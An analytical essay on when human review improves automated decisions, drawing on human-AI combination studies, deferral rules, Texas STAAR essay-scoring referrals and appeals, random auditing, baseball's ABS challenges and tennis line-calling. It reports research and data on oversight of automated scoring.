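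Vaccaro and colleagues found that, overall, combinations of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks.

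| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so in both cases reviewers improved accuracy only if they corrected wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoiled right ones. With the hotel reviews, people spoiled more answers than they corrected. With the birds, they cut the error rate from 27% to 10%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

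Results varied widely between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained. The AI systems are also old, and machines have since overtaken people at many tasks. A task that people did better in 2022, like the one with the birds, may now be one that machines do better, like the one with the hotel reviews. Comparing an organisation's machine directly with its reviewers is therefore a better way to predict what will happen there than using the average loss of 0.23. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, both popular remedies, made no significant difference on average.

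Recent studies often don't compare the accuracy of people using an automated tool with that of the tool alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check applications for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Across 204 paired comparisons, reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without it, up from about 88%. Without knowing how accurate the assistant would have been alone, a court can't tell whether keeping people in the process makes the results more accurate.

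A correction can also cause new problems when the system has to keep working afterwards. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested this with clinical AI systems that handled cases in stages. After a system's first error, a structured correction resolved the problem in 67–79% of cases, depending on the data source, while just telling the system it was wrong resolved 16–32%. But new and potentially harmful problems followed 28–33% of the structured corrections, compared with 16% of cases where nobody intervened. One likely reason is that the systems kept relying on a correction after the evidence had changed.

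These new problems show that a high correction rate can exaggerate the benefit of intervening in an unfinished task. An examiner who corrects an automated marker partway through a batch would need to check how it marks the remaining scripts, but one who changes the final mark on an essay doesn't face this risk. The new problems are not false overrides, because the system had already made a mistake in each case and nobody was replacing a final score.

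## Choosing which scores a person checks

People who review every score from an accurate scoring system can easily introduce more errors than they correct, and every reading costs money, so most organisations check only some scores. They can choose cases where the system's confidence is low, cases close to a pass mark, unusual cases or a random sample. Texas now uses all four methods for essays in the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), and it has published enough figures to judge most of these methods.

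### When a person's reading is worth its cost

An organisation should refer a case to a person when the expected loss from the machine's error is greater than the cost of the review plus the expected loss from the person's error. If M is the probability that the machine is wrong, H the probability that the person is wrong, L the loss from a wrong ruling and c the cost of a review, the rule is

M × L > c + H × L

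Suppose an essay decides whether a student gets a certificate. A wrong result does $200 of harm, and having a person mark the essay costs $5.

| Essay | Machine wrong | Person wrong | Expected loss if the machine decides | Review cost plus expected loss if a person decides | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close to the pass mark | 20% | 12% | $40 | $29 | Yes |
| B: rambling and very hard to judge | 40% | 40% | $80 | $85 | No |
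| C: clearly good | 1% | 0.5% | $2 | $6 | No |

The machine is least reliable on essay B, but a person is just as likely to get it wrong, so a review would waste $5. Dividing the rule by L gives M − H > c / L. With these costs, a review is worth paying for only if a person is more than 2.5 percentage points less likely than the machine to be wrong.

The idea goes back to work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, analysed a machine that can decline to decide, an ability called a reject option. The machine should reject a case when the probability of error exceeds a fixed threshold, which depends on how undesirable a rejection is compared with an error. Chow's rule is a special case of the referral rule in which all rejections are equally undesirable, whoever deals with the cases afterwards. If people got 12% of all essays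 wrong, the threshold in the example would be 12% + 2.5% = 14.5%, and the board would refer both A and B. Referring B would be a mistake, because people find some essays harder to score than others.

"Learning to defer" methods allow for people being more accurate on some cases than others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a classifier on cases with both the correct answer and an expert's answer. It has one output for each possible answer and one for deferring to the expert. With enough data, it learns to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than it is. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found that this method's estimates of the probability that the expert is right could be badly wrong, and could even exceed 100%. They fixed this by training a separate yes-or-no output for each possible answer and another for whether the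 expert is right.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) used past cases to learn when to rely on a diagnostic AI's score and when to defer to clinicians. On records from British breast screening, their method produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading by clinicians, with no more missed cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. However, the clinicians had made those readings during their ordinary work, and they might read cases differently if they saw only the difficult ones the method passed to them.

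H is harder to estimate for essays because doing so requires a standard better than one person's mark. If a board treats that person's mark as correct by definition, H is zero, and every essay with an uncertain machine score looks worth referring to a person, as long as the reading is cheap enough.

### How Texas refers essays

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state scored 3.2 million essays in its reading and writing tests. Normally two people mark an essay, each giving 0 to 3 for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. Texas adds their marks, so the maximum is 10.

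Cambium Assessment, a testing company, built the scoring engine to imitate this process. For ideas and again for conventions, one model predicts the first rater's mark and another predicts the second's. The models use measures of spelling, syntax, sentence variety and meaning. Each model gives a probability for every possible mark, and the engine combines these to find the most likely total. If both models give a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a 2, the most likely total is 3, but its probability is only 50%.

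Another statistical model uses these patterns to estimate how likely the engine's score is to match the final human score. Cambium ranked these estimates for essays it had kept out of training, and Texas refers any essay whose estimate would fall in the lowest tenth of that ranking. This threshold works more like a quota than the referral rule does, because it depends on how an essay ranks against others. With a better engine, Texas would still refer about a tenth of essays, even if few were worth checking.

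Cambium first trained the engine on essays from earlier trials. After the live test, it retrained the engine on some of that spring's essays and scored everything again. If either version's score for an essay had low confidence, a person's score counted, so Texas referred more than a tenth of essays to people for low confidence.

| Reason for referral | Texas's version | Share of essays, spring 2024 | What it tends to miss |
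|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Lowest tenth, under either version of the engine | 16.5% | Mistakes made with high confidence |
| Unusual response | Unfamiliar words or odd scores | 3.7% | Wrong marks on ordinary-looking essays |
| Random sample | About a tenth of the essays that don't get an automatic zero | 9.0% | Most individual mistakes |
| Close to a pass mark | One point below the next level | Not in use until December 2025 | Students above the line or further below it |

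People scored 29.2% of the essays overall. They did not see the engine's scores, and their own scores were final. Among seventh-grade essays, 24.3% went to a person because of low confidence alone. Cambium had designed each of the two versions to flag a tenth of essays, or at most 20% together, so at least one flagged more of the live essays than intended.

### Essays that are hard for people too

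The engine's scores agreed with people's scores much less often on the low-confidence essays than on the random sample, which contains both easy and hard essays. These figures are averages across the eight essay tasks.

| | Random sample | Low-confidence essays |
|---|---|---|
| Engine's total matches the human total, ideas | 54% | 38% |
| Engine's total matches the human total, conventions | 58% | 38% |
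| Two raters give the same mark | 67% | 55% |
| First model matches the first rater | 66% | 52% |
| Second model matches the second rater | 71% | 55% |

Low-confidence essays made up about a fifth of those that could have been referred for this reason. The engine matched people on an average of 54–58% of the random sample, so it must have matched them on roughly 60% of the essays where its confidence was higher. Even on the essays Texas left to the engine, then, people would have given a different total for ideas or for conventions about 40% of the time, usually by one point.

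The Texas Education Agency correctly took the low agreement as a sign that the threshold was finding difficult responses. But people also found these low-confidence essays difficult, and a model matched a rater about as often as another rater did. Many of the essays therefore resemble essay B, where replacing the machine's mark with one person's would achieve little.

Texas uses two raters, though, which strengthens the case for referral. On the low-confidence essays, a pair of raters has an estimated reliability of about 0.64 and the engine about 0.56, based on standard formulas that estimate reliability from agreement, here measured by QWK. In the random sample, the estimates are 0.85 for the pair and 0.87 for the engine. These estimates are rough because raters may share biases and an expert settles their larger disagreements. But they suggest that two people were somewhat more reliable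 than the engine where its confidence was low, and no more reliable overall.

Short written answers provide more direct evidence. In the random sample, the engine matched the final human mark on 87.1% of these answers, while two people matched each other on 84.8%. On low-confidence answers, the engine's agreement with the final mark fell to 72.5%, while agreement between two people fell only to 78.9%. The threshold therefore selected answers on which people had an advantage over the engine, as a good referral rule should.

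Texas could use the same data to better select essays for human review. Its random sample contains hundreds of thousands of essays with an engine score and two independent human marks. A model could be trained on these to predict where the two people will agree with each other but not with the engine. That would be closer to learning to defer than the current threshold, which predicts only whether the engine will match the final human mark. The model still couldn't detect mistakes that both raters shared.

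### Unusual responses

Texas also has people check responses with unfamiliar vocabulary and essays with odd scores, such as a very short essay that gets more than the minimum. The engine's programmers can't anticipate everything students might write, and a confidence estimate may be unreliable for an essay unlike any in the training data.

The results depended heavily on the reason for the flag. The retrained engine flagged about 65,000 essays and short answers for unfamiliar vocabulary, and experts gave almost all of them zero, including 97–100% of the essays, depending on the task. The Texas Education Agency suggested that it might stop referring these responses, which makes sense under the referral rule because the person nearly always reaches the same result.

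Experts' marks were much less predictable for essays with odd scores. In fifth grade, experts gave 33% of these essays a zero for ideas, 23% a 2, and 18% a 4 or more. Having a person read such essays could resolve some of the uncertainty, although the range of marks doesn't prove that the engine was wrong.

Some unusual responses never reach a person. The engine automatically gives zero to several kinds of essay, including those of eight words or fewer, those that copy at least 80% of their text from the test, and those written mostly in Spanish. These rules covered about 10% of essays, or some 320,000. The random sample seems to exclude them, because it amounts to almost exactly a tenth of the remaining essays. Most of these zeros are probably right, but if the copying rule wrongly gave zero to students who quoted a long passage and then discussed it, neither the confidence threshold nor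 the random sample would reveal the problem.

This gap may shrink. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Spring 2026 House Bill 8 Assessment Updates, Event #1296* (2026), only blank or nonsense essays will receive zeros on the test that replaces STAAR in 2027–28. Texas will then need another way to mark copied text, and it could check a random sample of the remaining automatic zeros at little cost.

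### One point below the next level

Texas places each student in one of four levels: Did Not Meet, Approaches, Meets and Masters. A state law, House Bill 8, requires Texas to rescore a student's writing if one more point would lift the student to the next level, without waiting for a request or charging the district. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, the law requires people to do this rescoring from 2027–28, but the agency chose to start with the December 2025 tests.

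Essays near a boundary are worth checking because one point can change a student's level, which may decide whether they graduate. The rule applies whether a machine or a person gave the first mark, which is sensible because people make mistakes on these essays too.

Three boundaries can cover a lot of students. Northside, a large San Antonio district, said the automatic process affected 23% of its reading tests in grades 3 to 8, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026).

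The rule cannot help a student two points below a boundary, even if the first mark was two points too low. Such errors are not rare, since the engine and the human raters differed by more than one point on ideas in about 10% of essays in the 2024 random sample, and on conventions in about 9%. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that one district used its own rescoring requests for students two points away. When the essay scale shrinks from 10 points to 6 in 2027–28, one point will cover a larger part of the scale, so the rule may catch more of these errors.

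It also checks only the scores just below the boundary. Suppose 1,000 students are one point below a level and another 1,000 have just reached it. Suppose also that, because raters vary, a second marking would raise 20% of essays by a point and lower another 20%. Rescoring the students below the line moves 200 of them up, but the 200 who would move down from just above it are not rescored. More students therefore reach the level, even if the original marks were neither harsh nor generous on average.

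Texas may well want this result. If wrongly holding a student back does more harm than wrongly letting one through, it makes sense to spend more on finding the first kind of error. But the rescoring can't show whether the engine is too harsh, since even a fair engine would appear to need many upward corrections. For the December 2025 tests, the Texas Education Agency (2026) gave districts both the original and the updated essay scores. Those pairs would be much more useful for judging the engine if the agency also rescored essays from a sample of students just above each boundary.

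### Checking the scores that could change the result

When an examination has several questions, an error on one answer matters only if it changes the candidate's overall grade. The board can therefore also choose which answers to check by considering both how likely the machine is to be wrong and how much a correction would change the result. In *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of choosing answers for people to score.

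Random sampling gives every answer the same chance of being checked. Uncertainty sampling favours answers with machine grades that have often been wrong. In one example, when the machine gave a "low B1" on a scale of language ability, people agreed only 61% of the time. Reward sampling favours answers where a person's grade is expected to change the candidate's overall score the most. It multiplies the probability of each grade a person might give instead by the change that grade would cause in the overall score, then adds up the results. An answer that couldn't change the overall score has almost no chance of being selected, even if its grade is doubtful.

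Singla and colleagues tested these methods on five scoring models, whose overall grades were right 67% of the time on average. When people could score 30% of the answers, random sampling raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, uncertainty sampling by 12.2 and reward sampling by 19.8. Choosing answers by their likely effect on the result more than doubled the gain from choosing them at random.

The averages overstate the benefit of uncertainty sampling because one of the five models was artificial. With a 40% budget, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 13 points on that model but by only about 2 points on the other four. The method was also crude, because it treated every answer with the same machine grade as equally doubtful. Texas estimates confidence for each essay separately, so its threshold might do better.

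Singla and colleagues also counted every human score as correct, so in their results even random checking by a person can only help. Real gains would be smaller, perhaps much smaller on answers where people disagree. In spring 2026, Texas raised more than 13,300 reading scores after districts asked for rescoring, and according to KSAT, people had given 42% of the original scores. This shows that human scores are sometimes changed on review, but not that people are less accurate than the engine, because the districts chose which tests to submit.

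Reward sampling and the Texas boundary rule are both based on the consequences of an error, but the Texas rule doesn't account for how likely an error is. It would rescore a student one point below a level even if the engine and two raters had all given the same mark. A rule that used both likelihood and consequences could rescore doubtful essays two points below a level before undisputed ones that are one point below. But it would be harder to explain to parents, and students with the same total might be treated differently.

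### What random checks are for

Random checks are meant to measure the whole system and find faults that nobody predicted. Referring low-confidence scores to a person can't do this, because a faulty engine may report high confidence in its wrong scores. Random checks are an inefficient way to correct individual scores, though, since in most of the cases checked the engine did as well as a person would.

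If a fault affects 1% of scores, a randomly chosen score has a 99% chance of being unaffected. The chance that 300 random checks all miss the fault is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected score. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the share of scores affected. A fault affecting one score in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 checks.

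Those 300 checks must come from the scores that the fault could affect. If it affects 1% of the answers to one question in a 20-question test, 300 checks spread over the whole test include only about 15 answers to that question, and the chance of catching an affected one falls to about 14%. A testing body that worries about separate faults in each question, grade or language therefore needs a sample for each.

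The calculation also assumes that a checker will recognise the fault, which is reasonable for a blank score or a missing file but not for an essay mark. Suppose the machine and the human raters already differ by more than one point on 10% of essays, about as often as they did when scoring ideas in Texas. A fault that causes large errors on 1% of essays would raise that figure to about 10.9%. Even if a board knew the normal rate exactly, it would need about 7,000 random checks, rather than 300, for an 80% chance of seeing the rise clearly.

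Texas has far more checks than that, and uses them to monitor the engine during the test as well as to retrain it. According to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*, the state agency said it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected response if the engine does not match human scoring well enough.

A scoring fault in Massachusetts shows why even a large sample may not be enough. In 2025, NBC10 Boston reported that automated scoring had given wrong marks to about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays in the state's tests. That is about 0.19%, so 300 random checks would have had only a 43% chance of including a wrongly marked essay. But people gave a second reading to about 10% of the machine-scored essays. If they chose those essays at random, they would have read around 140 of the wrongly marked ones. The wrong marks still went out to districts in the preliminary results,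 and a teacher in Lowell noticed that some of her third-graders' marks didn't fit their essays.

It is unclear why the second readings did not prevent this. The fault may have occurred after people had read the essays, or it may have been hard to see among ordinary disagreements. If large disagreements were as common in Massachusetts as in Texas, the fault would have raised their rate only from 10% to about 10.2%, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation even in a sample of 75,000. Looking for extreme differences, such as a zero from the machine and a high mark from a person, would be more likely to reveal this kind of fault, as would breaking the results down by question and by day. The Lowell teacher also had the advantage of knowing what her students could usually do.

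Random checks also can't find faults in scores outside the sample. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that Texas had given extra credit to about 27,200 students after content experts reviewed "text entry" answers, where students type a number, a word or a short phrase. The review covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores on 1.7% of them. Nine schools and five districts got better ratings as a result.

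The state agency said that the essay engine had scored none of these answers. The engine scores longer written responses, and the random sample in the 2024 study covered only those. Text-entry answers had their own scoring rules, which did not allow for everything students might type. The agency gave the example of a student who writes "ferst" when the correct answer is "first".

A random sample of 300 of these exams would have had a 99% chance of including at least one that the experts later changed. But a checker told only to compare "ferst" with the official list of accepted answers would have confirmed the original score, while the content experts could decide that the list was too narrow. The experts lowered no scores, so the 1.7% includes only students who deserved more credit under the new reading of the rules and leaves out anyone who had received too much.

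## Challenges and appeals by the people being scored

An organisation can also let the people affected by a score ask for it to be checked, since they often notice errors. A catcher sees each pitch from close behind the plate, and a teacher knows how well a student usually writes. But they also have reasons to dispute correct scores, so most schemes limit requests or charge for the ones that fail. A baseball team loses the right to challenge after two failed challenges, and Texas charges $50 to rescore a test if the score doesn't change.

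### Baseball's two-challenge rule

Baseball's automated ball-strike system (ABS) is a form of machine review. Under the rules MLB (2025) announced for the 2026 season, each team starts a game with two challenges. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and he must do so immediately by tapping his hat or helmet. Nobody may help him decide. ABS then checks the pitch, and the scoreboard shows the result. The process takes about 15 seconds.

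A team keeps its challenge if ABS overturns the call and loses it if the call stands, so the rule limits only failed challenges. In one game in April, the Minnesota Twins challenged nine calls and won eight, according to Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026). A team with no challenges left gets one more at the start of each extra inning.

Over the season, players made 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 per game, and ABS overturned 5,686 (54%) of the calls. KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* gives success rates of 59% for catchers, 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* explains that catchers have the best view, while a pitcher is 50 to 55 feet from the plate and often still moving when the ball gets there. Batters sometimes challenge out of frustration. Sports Illustrated's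 *Braves Have an Opportunity to Build a Competitive Advantage* (2026) reports that Atlanta's Chris Sale decided before the season to leave challenges to his catcher because he thinks all his pitches are strikes.

### Wrong on 54% of challenges but 7% of calls

Umpires get far fewer than half of their calls wrong, even though about half of the challenged calls are overturned. In 2025, the last season before challenges, they were right about 92.83% of the 368,898 pitches they had to call, according to MLB figures reported by AP. They averaged 152 calls and about 11 mistakes per game. Two weeks into the 2026 season, an MLB official put their accuracy at 93.5%.

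If umpires made mistakes at the 2025 rate throughout 2026, an average game looked like this:

| Calls | Number per game | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 4.35 | 2.3 | 54% |
| Not challenged | 147.7 | 8.5 | 6% |
| All | 152 | 10.9 | 7% |

Players challenged only about 3% of calls, but those calls were much more likely than usual to be wrong. Their challenges corrected about 22% of the umpires' mistakes, which raised the accuracy of the final calls from about 92.8% to 94.4%. If umpires were 93.5% accurate all season, the challenges corrected about 24% of their mistakes. These figures are approximate, partly because the zone MLB used to grade umpires in 2025 differed slightly from the ABS zone.

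Players win challenges partly by ignoring easy calls. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* found that in 2025 umpires were right 99.73% of the time on pitches more than a baseball's width from the edge of the zone, but only 82.2% of the time on closer ones. Challenging close pitches at random would therefore have succeeded about 18% of the time. Players won three times as often, so they could also tell, to some extent, which close calls were wrong. If nearly all their challenges were on close pitches, they challenged about 22% of the wrong calls on those pitches and 4% of the right ones.

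Overturn rates are an equally poor way to compare umpires. Among umpires with more than 100 challenges, KSL reports that ABS reversed Andy Fletcher most often, on 80 of 121 challenged calls (66%), and Jansen Visconti least often, on 43 of 102 (42%). But if 60 umpires each faced 110 challenges and all had the same underlying overturn rate of 54%, chance alone would spread their results from about 43% to 65%. An umpire's rate also depends on which mistakes players notice and how sure they want to be before they challenge. UmpScorecards avoids these problems by rating umpires on all their calls, as they stood before any challenge.

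### When a challenge is worth using

A team that loses a challenge may be unable to correct a worse mistake later. Let p be the probability that a call is wrong, G the value of correcting it and K the value of keeping the challenge. The player should challenge if

p × G > (1 − p) × K

which is the same as p > K / (G + K). Suppose keeping the challenge is worth 0.1 runs. If correcting the call is worth 0.2 runs, the player needs to be more than one-third sure that it is wrong. If correcting it is worth only 0.05 runs, he needs to be more than two-thirds sure. Near the end of a game, K is close to zero and almost any doubtful call is worth challenging.

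Players behaved roughly as this rule recommends. In each of the first three innings they made about 1,000 challenges and won 61% of them, while in the ninth they made 1,366 and won 40%. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), which covers the season up to mid-June, shows that players also won less often when the stakes were higher. They won 59% of challenges to the first pitch to a batter, but only 38% on a full count, when the call decides between a walk and a strikeout.

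The same data suggest that the limit discourages weak challenges. In the ninth inning, teams with two challenges left won 36% of their challenges, and teams with one left won 46%. The pattern was similar in the eighth. Teams with one challenge left seem to have wanted more certainty before using it, although they may also have been in different game situations.

A team that refused to challenge in the ninth inning unless it was 60% sure would win a larger share of its challenges but leave more mistakes uncorrected, so a low success rate isn't necessarily a sign of bad judgement.

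The limit can't be the main reason so many mistakes go uncorrected, though. Up to mid-June, teams made at most one challenge in 35% of their games, so they finished those games with at least one left. Baseball Savant (2026) calculates how many runs each player could have gained by challenging every wrong call that went against him while his team still had a challenge. The average catcher gained 40% of those runs, and Jonah Heim, the best catcher by the site's measure, gained 53%. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times and never challenged. Players have only a moment to decide, and on many wrong calls they presumably don't notice the mistake or aren't sure enough to act.

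### Why baseball didn't automate every call

ABS can call every pitch without an umpire's judgement, and MLB tried this in Triple-A, the level just below the major leagues. From 2023, ABS made all the calls in the first three games of each six-game series, and players could challenge the umpire's calls in the other three, according to Bleacher Report. MLB switched all Triple-A games to the challenge format midway through 2024.

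In an internal MLB poll of players and staff in Triple-A, reported by Michigan Public, 54% preferred challenges, 38% preferred umpires alone and 8% wanted full automation. MLB's commissioner, Rob Manfred, admitted that the league had expected everybody to want every call right, but players told him that full automation could harm the game in other ways. For example, it would make "framing" pointless, which is a catcher's skill at receiving a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike (*Robots calling balls and strikes in MLB?*, Los Angeles Times, 2024).

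The trials also gave MLB a good idea of how challenges would work. In spring training in 2025, major-league teams made just over four challenges per game and won about half. Each challenge added about 14 seconds. FanGraphs used similar rates to predict that challenges would correct 2.1 mistakes per game in 2026, slightly fewer than the actual 2.3.

Triple-A's accuracy figures were less useful. Its calls in 2025 were 93.1% correct with challenges, barely better than the major leagues' 92.8% without them. FanGraphs found that Triple-A was slightly less accurate on both close pitches and the rest. Its overall accuracy was higher only because its pitchers threw fewer close pitches.

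Full automation would have removed all of the roughly 11 mistakes per game, at least as ABS defines a mistake. MLB instead chose a system that leaves eight or nine of them in place. Manfred told Newsday (2026) that the league had never promised perfection and wanted to let players revisit a call when a lot depended on it. This is a weak argument on accuracy alone, because full automation would correct those calls too. A better argument is that players and fans enjoy the game more this way. That is a reasonable basis for a sport's decision, but students' enjoyment would hardly justify an exam board leaving most of its known errors uncorrected.

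Umpires had the opposite preference, according to Manfred. In remarks quoted in Dodger Blue's *Rob Manfred* (2025), he said that they were more receptive to ABS on every pitch because nobody would know what the umpire would have called, whereas a challenge reveals the mistake to a crowd of 48,000. Richie Garcia, a retired umpire, told AP that the system was embarrassing for umpires. Ted Barrett, who retired more recently, said that seeing a review overturn his call felt like failing at his job, but that he was also relieved his mistake hadn't made a team lose.

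Some umpires complained early in the season that people were holding them to a "near-impossible standard". The Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto said that umpires particularly disliked being overturned by less than a tenth of an inch. Their objection to those calls is reasonable, because the system's margin of error is about a sixth of an inch. Unlike ABS, baseball's video review of other decisions, such as whether a runner is safe, lets the call stand unless there is clear evidence against it. Calls stood for lack of clear evidence in 28% of those challenges in 2026.

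There is little public evidence about what umpires think of the system. FanSided reports that neither the league nor the umpires' union wanted umpires to discuss it publicly, so most of the evidence comes from Manfred, players and retired umpires.

### Texas districts that asked for rescoring

Appeals give people more time than challenges do to choose which scores to contest. In Texas, parents and school districts can ask the state to have a person rescore a student's STAAR test. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the Dallas district sent back more than 4,600 answers in 2024, and about 43% received more points. In 2025 it sent back 5,420 tests, and 35% of the scores rose. Alpine, a much smaller district in West Texas, sent back 79 tests and got higher scores on about 37%.

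Many people took these results as evidence against the scoring engine. The Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, said one bad year might be an outlier but two were a pattern. Cave (2025) made a similar argument in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, a post for a Texas teachers' group.

The Texas Education Agency replied that the increases affected a tiny share of all tests. By the end of July 2025, it had received requests to rescore about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests, and nearly 6,200 scores had changed. An agency official also told Alpine's superintendent that people had originally scored some of the essays sent for rescoring, that essay scores naturally vary, and that districts usually submit only tests with a reasonable chance of getting a higher score.

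The agency's first point is weak. Nobody rescored the other 99% of tests on request, so we can't infer much from the small number of increases about how many of those scores were too low. Its point about how districts choose tests is much stronger.

The results also look one-sided because the agency lets a rescored test gain points or stay the same, but not lose any. In Dallas, 35% of the scores rose. The other 65% included tests on which the second reader agreed with the first score, and possibly some the second reader would have scored lower.

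### Low marks rise even if the machine is fair

Suppose 400 students write essays that all deserve a 6. A machine gives 100 of the essays a 5, 200 a 6 and 100 a 7. Its marks average 6, so they have no overall bias upward or downward. A person then marks every essay again without seeing the machine's mark, and makes errors of the same size just as often.

| Machine's mark | Essays | Person gives more | Person gives the same | Person gives less |
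|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 | 200 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| All | 400 | 125 | 150 | 125 |

If teachers know that these students usually write essays worth a 6, they will send back only the 100 that got a 5, and 75% of those marks will go up. A newspaper could truthfully report that three-quarters of the disputed marks were too low, even though the machine has no bias. If the teachers sent back all 400 essays instead, as many new marks would be higher as lower, but under the Texas rule the public would see 125 increases and no decreases.

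Those 75 increases are still worth having, because all 100 students got less than their essays deserved and the teachers were right to complain. But the share of scores that rose shouldn't be used to estimate how the machine marks everybody.

The random sample that Texas uses to monitor the engine is a better test of whether it is harsh. If people give the sampled essays higher marks on average than the machine does, the machine is harsher than people. The state could also compare appeals fairly by using the same method to choose essays first marked by machine and essays first marked by people, then seeing which group's marks rose more.

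In July 2025, a Texas appeals court considered the rescoring results and ruled against districts that had sued over the tests. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring could show whether the machine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. His point is sound for a single essay but less convincing for thousands, because a consistent gap in a random sample would show that the machine was harsher than the people it is supposed to imitate, regardless of who was right about each essay.

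Selection may not fully explain the Dallas results. The district sent back about 450 third-grade tests in 2025, and scores rose on 85% of them, compared with roughly 30% of the tests it sent back from other grades. Nearly 40% of the third-grade scores went up by four points or more on a 10-point scale, far more than the usual disagreement between two readers. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests sent for rescoring. A difference this large is a good reason to suspect a separate fault in how Texas scored that grade, although districts may have chosen third-grade tests more carefully, for example by sending only those on which good students got very low marks. The third-grade essays in the state's random sample could help settle the question.

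### Mistakes that nobody contests

A scheme that relies on requests for review corrects only the mistakes that somebody notices, wants to correct and has the means to dispute. In baseball, every wrong call on a pitch hurts one of the teams, which then has a reason to object. Exams have no opposing side, and a student whose essay got two points too many has no reason to report it.

People with the same right to challenge can still benefit from it unequally. Over the 2026 season, the Cincinnati Reds gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges, while the Cleveland Guardians lost a net 13.4. That 30-run gap is only about 0.2 runs per game, and spotting bad calls is arguably another skill for players to compete on. But a student's result shouldn't depend on how well school staff spot marks that are too low.

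The $50 fee makes the inequality in Texas worse. It applies only if the score stays the same, so it discourages hopeless requests much as baseball's limit does. At that price, Dallas's roughly 3,500 unsuccessful requests in 2025 would have cost about $176,000, or $93 for each score that rose. A district can spread that risk over thousands of tests, but a parent with one child can't and, at the statewide success rate, would probably lose the $50.

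Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, thought parents at his school were unlikely to take the risk because most of the families have low incomes. The district paid instead and sent back 59 of the school's tests. Scores rose on 22 of them, and seven students went from failing their English exam to passing. Some of those students no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team. Students with the same marks in a district that didn't pay would have kept their failing scores. Dallas's requests equaled about a quarter of the statewide total that July.

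A district that pays for regrading may also choose tests for its own purposes. Arlington, another Texas district, appealed six schools' ratings and paid more than $170,000 to have people regrade 4,300 tests, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. Its superintendent said that many of the students were in a "marginal range" and that the district wanted to assess each of them accurately. All six schools moved up a letter grade. Texas uses these grades to compare schools, so a district that can afford to appeal may get higher grades than an equally good one that can't.

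Texas automatically rescores tests that fall one point below the next level, so those students no longer need anyone to notice a possible error or risk a $50 fee, but students further below still do. The state could help them by waiving the fee for low-income families and keeping it for districts, which send most tests in bulk and can more easily afford to pay for unsuccessful requests.

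## The authority, information and time a person needs to override

A human review doesn't help a student if the reviewer can't change a wrong score. To correct a mistake, a person has to notice it, know the right answer, act in time and have the authority to make the new ruling count. Someone who completely lacks one of these can't correct the mistake, however well they meet the other three conditions.

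To correct a wrong score, a reviewer must notice it, work out the right answer and get to it in time, and the organisation must accept the change. The correction rate is the product of the success rates at these four steps. If each step succeeds for 80% of the errors that reach it, only 41% of errors are corrected (0.8⁴). If the organisation accepts none of the changes, no errors are corrected, and better training won't help. Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions can make the results worse overall by changing too many scores that were right.

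Two incidents in professional tennis show how players can end up replaying a point even when a ball is clearly out and an official is there to say so.

### Cincinnati 2024: an answer that came too late to count

In a first-round match at the Cincinnati Open in August 2024, Brandon Nakashima hit a ball that his opponent, Taylor Fritz, thought was about a foot out. The live line-calling system made no call, so the rally went on. Then an automated voice said "stop, stop", and the chair umpire, Greg Allensworth, ordered the players to replay the point. The screens later showed that Nakashima's earlier shot had landed well out, but Allensworth stood by his decision because Fritz "didn't stop the point in time", according to Tennis.com's *ATP issues "common sense" rule change after electronic line-calling controversy*.

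Fritz objected that players shouldn't have to stop a point when a machine is calling the lines. He had good reason to keep playing, because a player normally loses the point by stopping for a ball that turns out to be in, and the tournament had no challenge system.

By the time Allensworth made his final decision, officials had noticed the missed call and knew the right answer from the system's own measurement of the ball. The answer came late, but the next point hadn't started, and they could easily have awarded this one to Fritz. The fourth condition was missing because the umpire treated a late answer as one that didn't count.

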